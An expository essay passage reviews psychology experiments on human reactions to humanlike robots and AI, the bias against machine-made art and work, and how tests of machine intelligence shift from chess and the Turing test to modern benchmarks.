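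### Robots that look human

Ferrari and colleagues came closer to measuring threat. In their first study, 182 people each looked at photographs of one robot. It was either a plainly mechanical robot, such as one shaped like a snake, a humanoid with a head and limbs but an obviously artificial surface, or an android built to copy a human body. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements about the damage the robot might do to people, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

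The average rating was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The gap between androids and mechanical robots is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw an android would give a higher rating than a random person who saw a mechanical robot about 70 per cent of the time. But 4 was the neutral answer, so on average even the people who saw androids disagreed that the robots would do damage.

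The four statements also mix pride with fear. One is that the robot "seems to lessen the value of human existence", which is close to what Turing meant by feeling humbled. Another is that it "will soon control humans", which someone could fear without caring whether humans rank above machines. Turing separated pride from fear by imagining a machine that people could always switch off, whereas Ferrari and colleagues averaged the statements into one score.

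The participants also rated how human the robot looked and how much of a mind it seemed to have. How human it looked statistically accounted for the difference in perceived damage, but its apparent capacity for feelings did not. In a second study, 51 psychology students, nearly all women, judged all three kinds of robot and said whether each made the differences between machines and humans seem "increasingly flimsy". Androids did so most, and these answers accounted for the damage students expected from androids.

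Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in the paper *I, Robot*, repeated this with two groups of Dutch students, first 55 and then 60, and found the same pattern. In the first group, androids scored an average of 4.12 for damage, just on the worried side of neutral, while mechanical robots scored 2.02. The androids' human looks again explained why they seemed to blur the boundary, but the feelings students attributed to them did not.

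Both teams measured the supposed cause and effect in the same questionnaire, so their statistics cannot show which came first. Finding androids sinister may make a student more inclined to agree that they blur the boundary between humans and robots. Also, one of the questions used to measure distinctiveness threat is whether the robot makes people wonder how robots and humans differ. For an android, this is close to asking whether it looks human. The evidence that lifelike robots worry people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so by threatening human identity.

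The worry has other explanations. Many people feel uneasy about things that look almost but not quite human, a pattern roboticists call the uncanny valley. One theory is that a human shape leads people to expect human movement, so an android's jerky movement violates that expectation. This theory could not explain the results above, because the participants saw only photographs.

### Machines that seem to have minds

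Müller and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Stein and Ohler in which people watched two digital characters have an emotional conversation. Some participants believed that humans controlled the characters, and others that a computer did. Some also believed the conversation was scripted, while others believed the characters acted on their own. People found the characters eeriest when they believed they were watching autonomous artificial intelligences. Müller and colleagues take this as support for the idea that attributing a mind to a machine can also threaten human distinctiveness, although their own studies pointed to appearance. Both appearance and perceived mind could matter, since their studies used photographs, which give people little reason to attribute feelings to a robot.

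Psychologists divide the mind that people perceive in others into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) explains why experience is more surprising than agency in a machine. People build machines to compute and carry out tasks, so they readily grant them some agency, but they regard feeling as a defining feature of humanity. A machine that feels should therefore threaten human distinctiveness more than one that only acts.

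In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) had participants read descriptions of an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The Sentience Institute, which employs some of the researchers, reports the results of four such experiments with 2,702 people. Sentience did more to make people attribute a mind to the AI and care about its treatment, but autonomy made them feel more threatened.

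This result fits fear better than pride. If people were mainly defending the traits they consider most human, the sentient AI should have threatened them more than the autonomous one. An autonomous AI is harder to control, which is a reason to worry about it whatever one thinks of human uniqueness. Describing the AI as sentient also made people think it was more autonomous, so some of the threat from sentience may have come from autonomy. But people also value their own autonomy, so an autonomous machine could hurt their pride as well as frighten them.

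Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, distinguish "realistic" threats, such as those to people's safety and resources, from threats to human identity and uniqueness. They conclude that autonomous robots pose both. A worker who opposes a robot because it may take her job and a philosopher who opposes it because it makes humanity less special could give the same answer if researchers asked them only whether they felt threatened.

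Another explanation is the fear of death rather than pride. According to terror management theory, people manage this fear by holding on to beliefs that give their lives meaning, and they defend those beliefs harder when reminded that they will die. Yogeeswaran and colleagues list the theory among several proposed explanations of why humanlike robots disturb people, and credit this use of it to MacDorman and Ishiguro in 2006. An android might remind people of death because it looks like a lifeless body. However, researchers who repeated the theory's standard experiments, including a large group of laboratories working together, have often failed to find the predicted effect, so it would be unwise to base an explanation of people's views about AI on the theory.

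### When machines lower people's view of humans

People do not always defend human uniqueness against machines that resemble them. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that a more humanlike machine can make people think less highly of humans.

The explanation comes from research on how people use examples. After thinking about a politician caught in a scandal, people trust politicians in general less, because they treat the example as typical of the group. Psychologists call this assimilation. When an example seems too extreme to be typical, people instead use it as a standard of comparison and move their judgement away from it. This is called a contrast effect. People rate themselves as less athletic after comparing themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan, but more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, a more moderate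 example.

Kim and McGill argue that a machine with emotional abilities seems similar enough to humans to count as an example of a mind. Because people still think it has less of a mind than a person does, they lower their view of humans toward their view of the machine, an effect called assimilation.

In their first experiment, 195 people watched a video of the robot Atlas, either dancing or doing parkour (running and jumping over obstacles). Everyone read the same description of the robot. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. They were then somewhat more willing to support treating workers badly, for example by replacing factory meals with shakes or housing workers in tiny capsule rooms. Their average support was 3.04 on a seven-point scale, against 2.64 for the others. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation gives the effect size

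$$d = \frac{3.04 - 2.64}{1.05} \approx 0.38.$$

Assuming that support follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the dance would show more support than a randomly chosen viewer of the parkour about 61 per cent of the time. If there were no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

In the second experiment, half of the 451 participants read the ordinary description of Atlas, and the other half also read that it had the superhuman ability to see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. All participants then rated people in general on a dehumanisation scale, where a higher score means seeing people as shallower, colder or less self-controlled.

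| | Robot dancing | Robot doing parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary description | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Superhuman vision added | 2.83 | 3.16 |

When the robot had ordinary abilities, seeing it dance rather than do parkour lowered people's view of humans. When it had X-ray vision, seeing it dance had the opposite effect. Kim and McGill propose that X-ray vision reminded people that the robot was a different kind of thing, which led them to contrast humans with it.

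Superhuman vision improved the ratings of humans only when the robot danced. With the parkour robot it lowered them slightly, which could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that superhuman machines in general make people think better of humanity. Everyone in the experiment saw a robot, so there is no baseline to compare the scores with. The dancing robot's superhuman vision may have raised people's view of humans, or it may only have offset a drop caused by seeing a robot dance. Seeing X-rays also does not challenge human intelligence in the way that a machine doing better science than people would.

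Kim and McGill also tested whether feeling threatened could explain their results. They asked participants whether the robot lessened the value of human existence and made people like them less important. Accounting for their answers did not change the pattern. This is evidence against the idea that people looked down on others because the robot had hurt their pride, though the test relies on participants noticing such feelings and admitting to them.

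Their third experiment is the most relevant to machine intelligence. It compared three invented medical programs: a virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions, a diagnostic program that made intricate analyses, and a simple program that summarised questionnaires. Hearing about the therapist slightly lowered the 651 participants' view of humans compared with hearing about either of the others. The diagnostic program had no detectable effect in either direction compared with the simple program.

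In the fourth experiment, 280 people read either that AI had astonishing emotional abilities or that it could not really feel. They then rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human).

| | Read that AI has emotional abilities | Read that AI cannot really feel |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 41 | 27 |
| An average person | 78 | 83 |
| Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |

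In the prize draw in the last row, participants read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose between gift cards from Amazon and Costco. Kim and McGill interpret the extra choices of Amazon as indifference to its workers. But an article praising AI might also just make people like technology companies more, so the choice is weaker evidence than the ratings. There was also no neutral article for comparison. Reading that machines cannot feel may have raised people's opinion of humans, which would resemble what Santoro and Monin found.

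The two sets of experiments are compatible because Santoro and Monin asked which attributes are essential to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how fully people have human qualities. Someone could think warmth is essential to being human and also think most people are rather cold. The machines also differed. Santoro and Monin's participants thought AI lacked love and personality, so they could treat those traits as essential to being human. This was harder in Kim and McGill's experiments, where the machines had emotional abilities.

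### Reactions since ChatGPT

Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. In their SPSP summary, they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by advances in AI. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing because people were constantly hearing about new achievements. But constant news might equally make people stop caring. People may also now classify some of the twenty attributes differently. For example, a person who chats with an AI system for an hour each evening might well say it has a personality and a sense of humour.

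*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants rated their own capacities to act and to feel, and how uniquely human these capacities are, before and after seeing a language model's answers. Afterwards, they rated their own capacities more highly but considered both kinds less uniquely human. The lower uniqueness ratings are close to the opposite of defending human uniqueness, and are what one would expect if people took the model's performance as evidence. They are compatible with Santoro and Monin's finding, since something can be essential to humans without being unique to them, as breathing is. The higher self-ratings may be a way of making up for the loss of uniqueness. But people sometimes change their answers just because they are answering a second time, and a before-and-after comparison does not by itself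 rule this out.

*Moving the Goal Posts* reports the closest later parallel to Santoro and Monin's finding, in judgments of art. It compares what people wrote in Reddit art forums and in reviews on the website Artnet before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, they gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. Much else changed over the same period, but an experiment supports the same conclusion. People judging a human-made sculpture put more weight on such criteria if they had first judged an AI-made one than if they had seen only human work. In other experiments, including those in *Defending humankind* (2023), only the label on a work changed, and people liked the work less when they believed a machine had made it.

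All of these experiments measure reactions soon after a brief encounter. Little is known about how prolonged use of AI changes what people think and expect of humans, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's project *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*. How long the reactions last matters, because a reaction that fades in a week would not explain why somebody has rejected thinking machines for thirty years.

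### Is human-centredness innate or learned?

Comparing countries can suggest how much of people's reaction to machines is learned and how much reflects a common human tendency. The evidence is mixed. *CompanionSim* (2026) includes a study of how people in four countries, among them Nigeria and India, rated chatbots that did or did not behave like companions. Baseline ratings differed substantially between countries, and Nigerian raters saw chatbots as more likeable and more humanlike. But reactions to the companion-like behaviour itself did not differ significantly between countries.

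People may therefore learn from their culture how human a chatbot seems, yet respond similarly when it acts more like a friend. This does not show that the response is innate, because a study can miss real differences between countries, and people who already use chatbots may have learned the same habits from the same products. The ratings also measured qualities such as trust and likeability, not a wish to keep humans special.

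Worry about robots is evidently not confined to Europe and America. It also appears in Japan, which people often describe as unusually fond of robots. Ferrari and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which Kamide and others showed 900 people videos of humanoids and androids and analysed their spontaneous comments. Many feared that the robots would serve evil ends or threaten human relationships and identity. Comments from one country cannot show whether the worry is stronger or weaker there than elsewhere.

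Research on children could reveal more about what is innate, because adults have had decades to absorb ideas about humans and machines. Developmental psychologists disagree about whether young children begin by reasoning about other animals from what they know of humans, or pick up this habit during their preschool years. A child might assume, for instance, that a bee has a heart because people do. The dispute is about descriptive anthropocentrism, not the normative kind.

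### From feeling threatened to disbelieving

Turing accused people of denying that machines could think because they disliked the idea. These experiments provide much more evidence about the dislike than about the denial. They mainly measured what people consider essential to humans, how threatening or likeable a machine seems, and how people regard one another. None tested whether a threat to human uniqueness makes people less likely to believe that machines will surpass human intelligence.

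Ferrari and colleagues came closest to asking such a question with the statement that the robot "will soon control humans". Agreeing with it raised a participant's threat score. If threatened people defended themselves by denying that machines could ever take over, they would have disagreed with the statement and scored lower, just as calm people would. The scale is therefore a poor test of Turing's charge.

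In a better experiment, researchers would show everyone the same evidence about what machines can do, but describe it to some people as a humiliation for humanity and to others as a human achievement. They would then ask everyone how likely machines are to surpass humans by a certain date. If wounded pride produces disbelief, the first group should give lower probabilities. The researchers would also have to ask separately how much people fear the outcome, because feeling threatened may make people think it more likely.

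## Why the same work is valued less when a machine made it

To test whether people value work less because a machine made it, researchers show everyone the same work and tell them, at random, that a person or a machine made it. A reliable difference in the ratings must come from the label. Many people say they dislike AI art because it is bad, but if that were their only reason, they would rate the same work equally whichever label it had.

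### One work, two labels

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, 129 people rated the logic of two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. About nine in ten correctly guessed which was the AI's, and on average they rated it lower. Because the texts were different, the lower rating could reflect prejudice against AI or a worse text. Some readers gave the AI's text too much credit, praising it for citing studies that the AI had invented.

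*Defending humankind*, by Kobe Millet and colleagues, reports four experiments with 1,708 participants in total, one using music and the others paintings or art posters. People felt less awe at the same work when they thought a machine had made it, and they rated it as less creative wherever the researchers asked about creativity. In the largest experiment, with 800 people, they were also less willing to buy the poster, though the purchase was hypothetical. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) summarises the experiments.

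Millet and colleagues also measured how strongly each participant believed that only humans can be creative. Let $H$ be the strength of that belief, and let $M$ be 1 if the label names a machine and 0 if it names a person. A simple model of the rating is

$$\text{rating} = a - bM + cH - kMH.$$

The machine label then lowers a work's score by $b + kH$ points. Millet and colleagues found a larger penalty among stronger believers, so $k$ is positive. It would be zero if the belief made no difference to the penalty.

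The researchers conclude that people rate AI art lower to protect a worldview in which creativity belongs to humans. But the same pattern would appear if people were simply applying their beliefs consistently. Someone who has concluded that creativity requires intentions, and that programs have none, will naturally call a machine's painting less creative. Her belief is descriptively anthropocentric and may be mistaken, but she need not feel threatened. The researchers also measured the belief instead of assigning it at random, so the strong believers may have differed from the others in other ways, such as having seen more bad AI art.

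### How large the penalty is

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of many such experiments. The search covered work published between January 2017 and September 2024 and produced 191 effect sizes, according to *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026). De Rooij's three main results draw on 159.

| Kind of reaction | Examples | Studies | Effect sizes | Average penalty |
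|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Colour, shape | 6 | 16 | Small |
| Feeling and preference | Beauty, awe, liking | 27 | 94 | Small |
| Meaning | Profundity, creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate |

Psychologists usually call a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations small and one of about 0.5 moderate. If ratings follow a bell curve and the gap is $d$ standard deviations, the chance that someone told "human" gives a higher rating than someone told "machine" is

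$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A gap of 0.2 gives 56 per cent and a gap of 0.5 gives 64, against 50 with no bias, so even the moderate penalty leaves a great deal of overlap between the two groups.

Dolan reports that the penalty was stronger among older people and in online experiments, and nearly disappeared in some settings. De Rooij compares it with the early hostility to photography and thinks it may fade too. That is possible, but a difference between old and young people at one time can't show whether the young will keep their attitudes as they age.

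*When AI Does the Work* reports a larger experiment, with nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Between February and April 2025, Nikolova and colleagues told participants about the problem of drinking too little water and asked them to rate three slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone rated the same slogans, but some participants read that a marketing professional had written them and others that AI-powered marketing software had. Participants rated how meaningful they found the task before and after doing it, and could suggest their own slogan at the end.

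| What participants rated | Penalty for the AI label, in standard deviations | Chance that someone told "human" gives the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the author's ability to write a good slogan | 0.37 | 60% |
| Quality of the slogans | 0.11 | 53% |
| Change in how meaningful the task felt | 0.07 | 52% |

The effect on meaning is tiny, at 0.09 of a point on a seven-point scale, and it was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two countries. Among Dutch participants who believed that a professional had written the slogans, the meaning rating fell by 0.47 of a point between the start and the end of the task. Doing the task apparently lowered the rating much more than learning that software had written the slogans did.

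The AI label had a more noticeable effect on effort. About 26 per cent of people offered a slogan, and the label lowered that rate by 3.4 percentage points, a reduction of 13 per cent. Most of the drop came from the Dutch, whose rate fell by more than four percentage points, while the American rate fell by less than one. The difference between the countries could be due to chance.

Pride could have had the opposite effect by making people want to show that a human could do better. Nikolova and colleagues considered this possibility in advance and found no sign of it overall. They cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which readers who believed that ChatGPT had written a story later typed about 19 per cent more words in a copying task. But only people who chose to continue did the copying, so those who remained in each group may not have been comparable.

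*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers uses of AI beyond art and slogans, from medicine and investment to transport, and combines 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people. The average penalty is 0.21 standard deviations, or 56 per cent in the terms used above. According to the analysis's published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, the penalty was 0.38 when the same people judged both human and AI and 0.19 when separate groups judged them. People seem to care more about whether a human or AI did the work when the experiment invites them to compare. Some evidence from art suggests that comparing makes people think better of the human work rather than worse of the machine's.

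### Other reasons for the penalty

The theory of distinctiveness threat predicts that people will rate a machine's poem lower because it intrudes on something human. They might also do so for at least four other reasons, each of which suggests a different way to remove the penalty.

| Proposed reason | What should remove the penalty |
|---|---|
| Human uniqueness | Persuading people that creativity was never exclusive to humans |
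| Less effort | Telling them that the human and the machine put in equal work |
| Lost authenticity | Using works in which nobody expects to find the author's own experience |
| Sympathy with displaced workers | Guaranteeing that no artist loses income |
| Doubts about quality | Giving good evidence that the machine is as skilled as the human |

Sixteen online experiments on poems and stories written by ChatGPT offer evidence on the roles of effort and authenticity. In an early experiment with 2,755 people, labeling the work as AI-written reliably lowered enjoyment but not ratings of creativity or quality. In the next, 2,753 people read stories by a newer model, and the label lowered all three.

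The researchers also asked those readers how much effort had gone into the story and how authentic, meaningful, moving and human it seemed. Accounting statistically for any one of these answers made the penalty disappear, and at equal perceived effort the AI label even seemed to help. But this doesn't single out effort as the explanation, because the other four answers worked almost as well. A reader who dislikes a story will probably rate it lower on every question, so these statistics can't show which objection came first.

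A better test would vary effort and authorship separately. Researchers could credit the same poem to a person who wrote it in a minute, a person who spent a month on it, a program that produced it at once, or a program that ran for a month and discarded thousands of drafts. If the penalty is about effort, readers should also rate the poem lower when they are told a person wrote it in a minute.

The researchers did vary the characters in a story, which tests authenticity more directly. They gave 2,739 people stories about humans, animals or aliens. The penalty in ratings of creativity and enjoyment was smaller for stories about aliens, but about the same for stories about animals as for stories about people. The alien result would make sense if readers want an author to have lived through something like the events described, since no human author has been an alien. But that explanation would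 also predict a smaller penalty for stories about animals.

People can value authenticity without being prejudiced against machines. They pay far less for a perfect copy of a painting than for the original, even though a human forger made the copy. They care about where an object came from, and a love poem made by a machine has a different origin from one that a man wrote to his wife.

There is little evidence on whether people value machine-made work less out of sympathy with displaced workers. Someone who wants to support human writers should be less willing to pay for a machine's story. Nikolova and colleagues report that Abel and Johnson offered 654 Americans the chance to pay to read the end of a story. Readers who thought ChatGPT had written it judged it less authentic and less creative, but were willing to pay just as much. This counts somewhat against sympathy, though the readers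 may have doubted that their money would reach any writer. De Rooij found that people see the colours of a picture as less vivid when they think a machine made it. Sympathy for painters does not easily explain this, though a general dislike, from sympathy or another cause, could have affected how people judged the colours.

Doubts about quality can matter even though the work is identical, because people are unsure of their own taste and treat the author's reputation as further evidence. Diners do this with the price of a wine. Suppose that a person's rating is a weighted average of their own impression and what they expect from such an author, with weight $v$ on the expectation. Two large groups who see the same slogans should have the same average impression. The label then changes the average rating by

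$$v \times (\text{expectation of a professional} - \text{expectation of software}).$$

In the experiment by Nikolova and colleagues, the AI label lowered trust in the author's ability by about 0.38 of a point on a five-point scale and ratings of the slogans by about 0.09. If participants based about a quarter of their rating on the author's reputation ($0.09/0.38 \approx 0.24$), the loss of trust would explain the whole drop in ratings, even if pride played no part. However, participants answered the trust question after reading the slogans, so disliking the slogans may have lowered their trust instead.

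Low expectations of AI writing were reasonable a few years ago, but the evidence for them is not strong. *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation* combines 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025 and finds no significant difference between human and AI ideas. The models tested, up to GPT-4, are now old.

Expectations cannot fully explain the penalty either. *Descriptive Statistics* groups the experiments that described the AI's performance by how it compared with the human's. The penalty was 0.53 standard deviations when the AI was described as worse, 0.23 when it was described as equally good, and 0.11 when it was described as better, which was not reliably different from zero. People evidently respond to quality, but they still marked down an AI described as equally good. Some of them may not have believed the description.

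A flaw in the labels affects all these explanations. Participants often compare software with "a marketing professional" or "a poet", which implies skill as well as humanity. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the penalty was 0.27 when the human was an expert and practically zero when the human was not. If people marked machines down merely for not being human, they should have rated the amateur's work above the machine's too. This is the best evidence against a purely anthropocentric explanation, although the experiments with amateurs may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

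The penalty also depends on how independently the machine works. It was 0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and 0.05, not reliably different from zero, for AI with limited autonomy. In Dolan's article, de Rooij complains that many art experiments present AI as an artist working alone, when real artists mostly use it as a material. When AI helps a painter, the painter still contributes effort and experience and keeps the job, so almost every explanation predicts a smaller penalty.

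Human-centred beliefs probably explain part of the penalty for machine-made work, since the penalty was larger among people who held those beliefs more strongly in experiments by Millet and colleagues. Expectations of skill probably explain at least as much. How much effort, authenticity and sympathy each contribute to the rest is unknown, because hardly any experiment has varied one of them while holding the others fixed.

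### When people prefer the machine

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than an equally good human. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they named algorithm appreciation. People in their experiments generally gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates and forecasts when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

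Both findings can be right because the 440 effect sizes in *Not all AI is created equal* vary so much. By the calculation in *Descriptive Statistics*, a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a penalty of 1.20 standard deviations to an advantage of 0.78. People can therefore be modestly averse to the machine on average and still clearly prefer it in many particular tasks. Such a preference can occur even in art. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) asks what "a shift in art preference to favour synthetic creations" might do to how people think about art.

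In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's factual knowledge of AI and found that those who knew less were usually more willing to use it. Students who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it for their assignments, and the pattern also appeared in a comparison of 27 countries. Most people expect the opposite. When 36 executives at an insurance company were asked which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose the more knowledgeable ones.

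Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can judge whether a joke is funny may suppose that it has a sense of humour and feel awe, while someone who knows that it matches patterns is less impressed. This explanation fits their finding that the relationship reversed for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more about AI were keener on it.

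This finding fits poorly with the explanation that people are defending their wounded pride. The people most likely to see humour or feelings in a machine were the most willing to use it. If pride were the reason, they should have been the most hostile, because a machine that seems to have such qualities should offend people who think of them as human. Millet and colleagues found that a machine label reduces awe, but they measured awe at the artwork, whereas Tully and colleagues measured awe at what the machine could do. A person could find a picture dull and still be astonished by the machine that made it.

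### Valuing the work and rating the machine

The figures in *Descriptive Statistics* show people's liking for what a machine makes diverging from their belief that it is capable. Negative numbers mean people favoured the human.

| Kind of response | 2015–2019 | 2020 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements, such as of competence | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.32 | −0.19 |

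In the more recent experiments, people on average judged AI to be about as competent as humans, but they still felt less warmly towards it and were less inclined to choose it. The experiments had all come out by 2023, so the chatbots of the last three years can explain little of the change in judgements.

In the studies by Tully and colleagues, too, people could think AI capable and still be reluctant to use it. Those who knew more about AI generally thought it more capable and more ethical than others did, and feared it less, yet they were less willing to use it.

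A low rating sometimes does reflect doubt about the machine's ability. The Americans and Dutch who rated the slogans had less confidence in software than in a professional to write a creative one, and this was the largest effect in that experiment. But they were judging the software of 2025 on one small task, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they thought machines would ever write better slogans than people, and no evidence of whether machines could surpass human intelligence.

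People may use "creative", like "understand", for a quality that no performance could show. Someone might call a picture uncreative because nobody meant anything by it. She could agree that machines will paint better than any human by next year and still not want their pictures on her wall, just as a shopper may pay extra for a hand-knitted jumper while knowing that a machine knits more evenly.

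## How the tests of intelligence change after machines pass them

When a machine does something that seemed to require intelligence, people can conclude either that the machine is intelligent or that the task never required intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, complained in *Machines Who Think* that every time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine does it.

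In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), McCorduck says that the passion and fury people bring to the subject make her suspect they are defending human superiority. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an explanation that doesn't require such a motive. He said that a piece of intelligence stops seeming magical once researchers work out how to produce it.

Santoro and Monin's finding is a different pattern, because their participants did not value logic less after reading about AI.

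### Chess and Go

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a chess program would ever beat everyone, and guessed that only one with general intelligence could. He thought such a program would be as temperamental as a person and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Before Deep Blue, the former world champion Mikhail Tal argued in TIME's *In Chicago Playing Hitech Computer Chess* that chess takes imagination and computers have none.

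In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story, quotes Hofstadter: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a player could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping wings. His book had treated chess as a creative pursuit like music and literature, but he now ranked it below them because he thought they required a soul.

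This looks like the AI effect, but Hofstadter also had evidence. He had expected that brilliant chess would come only with general intelligence, and Deep Blue played brilliantly without it. Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the machine could only produce extremely good moves. It could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

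Still, Deep Blue showed only that a machine can play superb chess without thinking as Kasparov does. It did not show that a person could play that well without thinking, or that the machine wasn't thinking in some other way. Hofstadter, who was mainly interested in how people think, says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* that we learn nothing from Deep Blue's chess about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. That is a good reason for a student of the human mind to ignore Deep Blue, but it doesn't settle whether the machine was intelligent.

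Other experts did not change their standards. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, said that Deep Blue was thinking. He believed that human thought consists largely of recognising patterns and knowing where to search, and Deep Blue discarded useless moves without examining them fully. The philosopher John Searle called this "baloney". He said that chess is mathematically trivial, since every position has a best move, and that human intelligence requires consciousness. Searle had already published a book arguing against mechanical thought, so he did not invent this requirement to exclude Deep Blue.

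Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a rematch in May 1997. George Johnson remarked in *Man Still Most Interesting Computer* that the result was easy to explain away, as no more surprising than if Kasparov had lost a race against a train. But many people had thought that chess, unlike running fast, required a mind. Johnson found the result eerie because he regarded Kasparov's brain as another kind of computer.

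After the first match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. AlphaGo won at Go in 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It mastered chess the same way. It still searched ahead, but it used what it had learned to choose which moves to examine. By Simon's standard, AlphaZero had a better claim to be thinking than Deep Blue did.

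Anyone who had dismissed Deep Blue only for its brute force should therefore have been more impressed by AlphaZero. McCorduck was impressed, and wrote that AlphaZero could be said to understand the game. But she also notes that, according to a 2017 survey of the field, champion programs faltered if the task changed even slightly. This objection would have applied equally to Deep Blue, so critics did not need to invent it for Go programs.

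### The Turing test

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. Many people have used this figure as a pass mark, though he didn't offer it as one. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. He expected people to widen the word "thinking" to include machines, which is the reverse of the AI effect.

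In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of its judges that it was human. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its bad English and ignorance. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite the program in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* as evidence that a machine can pass such a test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

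The result was much clearer in March 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested the language model GPT-4.5. Each judge had to choose between the model and a real person, and judges took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time, according to the university's Erika Johnson. They were therefore right only 27 per cent of the time, which is well below Turing's 70 per cent and also below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

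A score above 50 per cent is odd, because a machine can't be more human than a human. The judges must have had an idea of how people write that the model fitted better than the people did. Jones and Bergen's result is excellent evidence that the model could imitate a person in conversation. It is weaker evidence of intelligence, because a very clever person or machine might not fit the judges' idea.

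*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis, defends a more human-centred standard than Turing's. It argues that our concept of a thinking being depends first on human appearance and only then on coherent answers, so a machine must make us picture a human being to count as thinking. This may describe how people usually decide, but an intelligent alien that looked nothing like a human would fail the test.

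### Benchmarks and the quarrel in Nature

Researchers now compare models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring answers. Models soon do so well on many of these that researchers can no longer tell the best ones apart. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in Nature in January 2026, reported that models were scoring above 90 per cent on a popular exam called Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, which wrote the paper, therefore made a harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam, with questions at the frontier of human knowledge.

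The exam's makers tried draft questions on leading models and discarded those that the models answered well. This guaranteed low scores for those models, so the scores are poor evidence of how far the models were from human ability. The makers were not claiming that the old exam had required no knowledge, just as a teacher who sets a harder paper after the whole class scores 95 per cent isn't denying that the pupils learned the earlier material.

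*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a stronger objection to benchmarks, which François Chollet made in 2019, before the models that now pass them existed. He argued that benchmarks measure skill and not intelligence. With enough training data, a developer can give a program a great deal of skill without giving it any general ability to reason. On this view, a model's score matters less than how well it handles tasks nobody has prepared it for.

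On 2 February 2026, four days after the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, Nature published the comment in which Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can. Daily Nous quotes their view that no single test is decisive and that we should infer intelligence from behaviour, as we do with other people.

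They describe three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert work such as solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They hold that the best models have reached the first two, and that demanding the third would be unfair because few humans reach it. Belkin told Erika Johnson that the subject is emotionally charged because it challenges human exceptionalism, and compared this challenge to those posed by Copernicus and Darwin.

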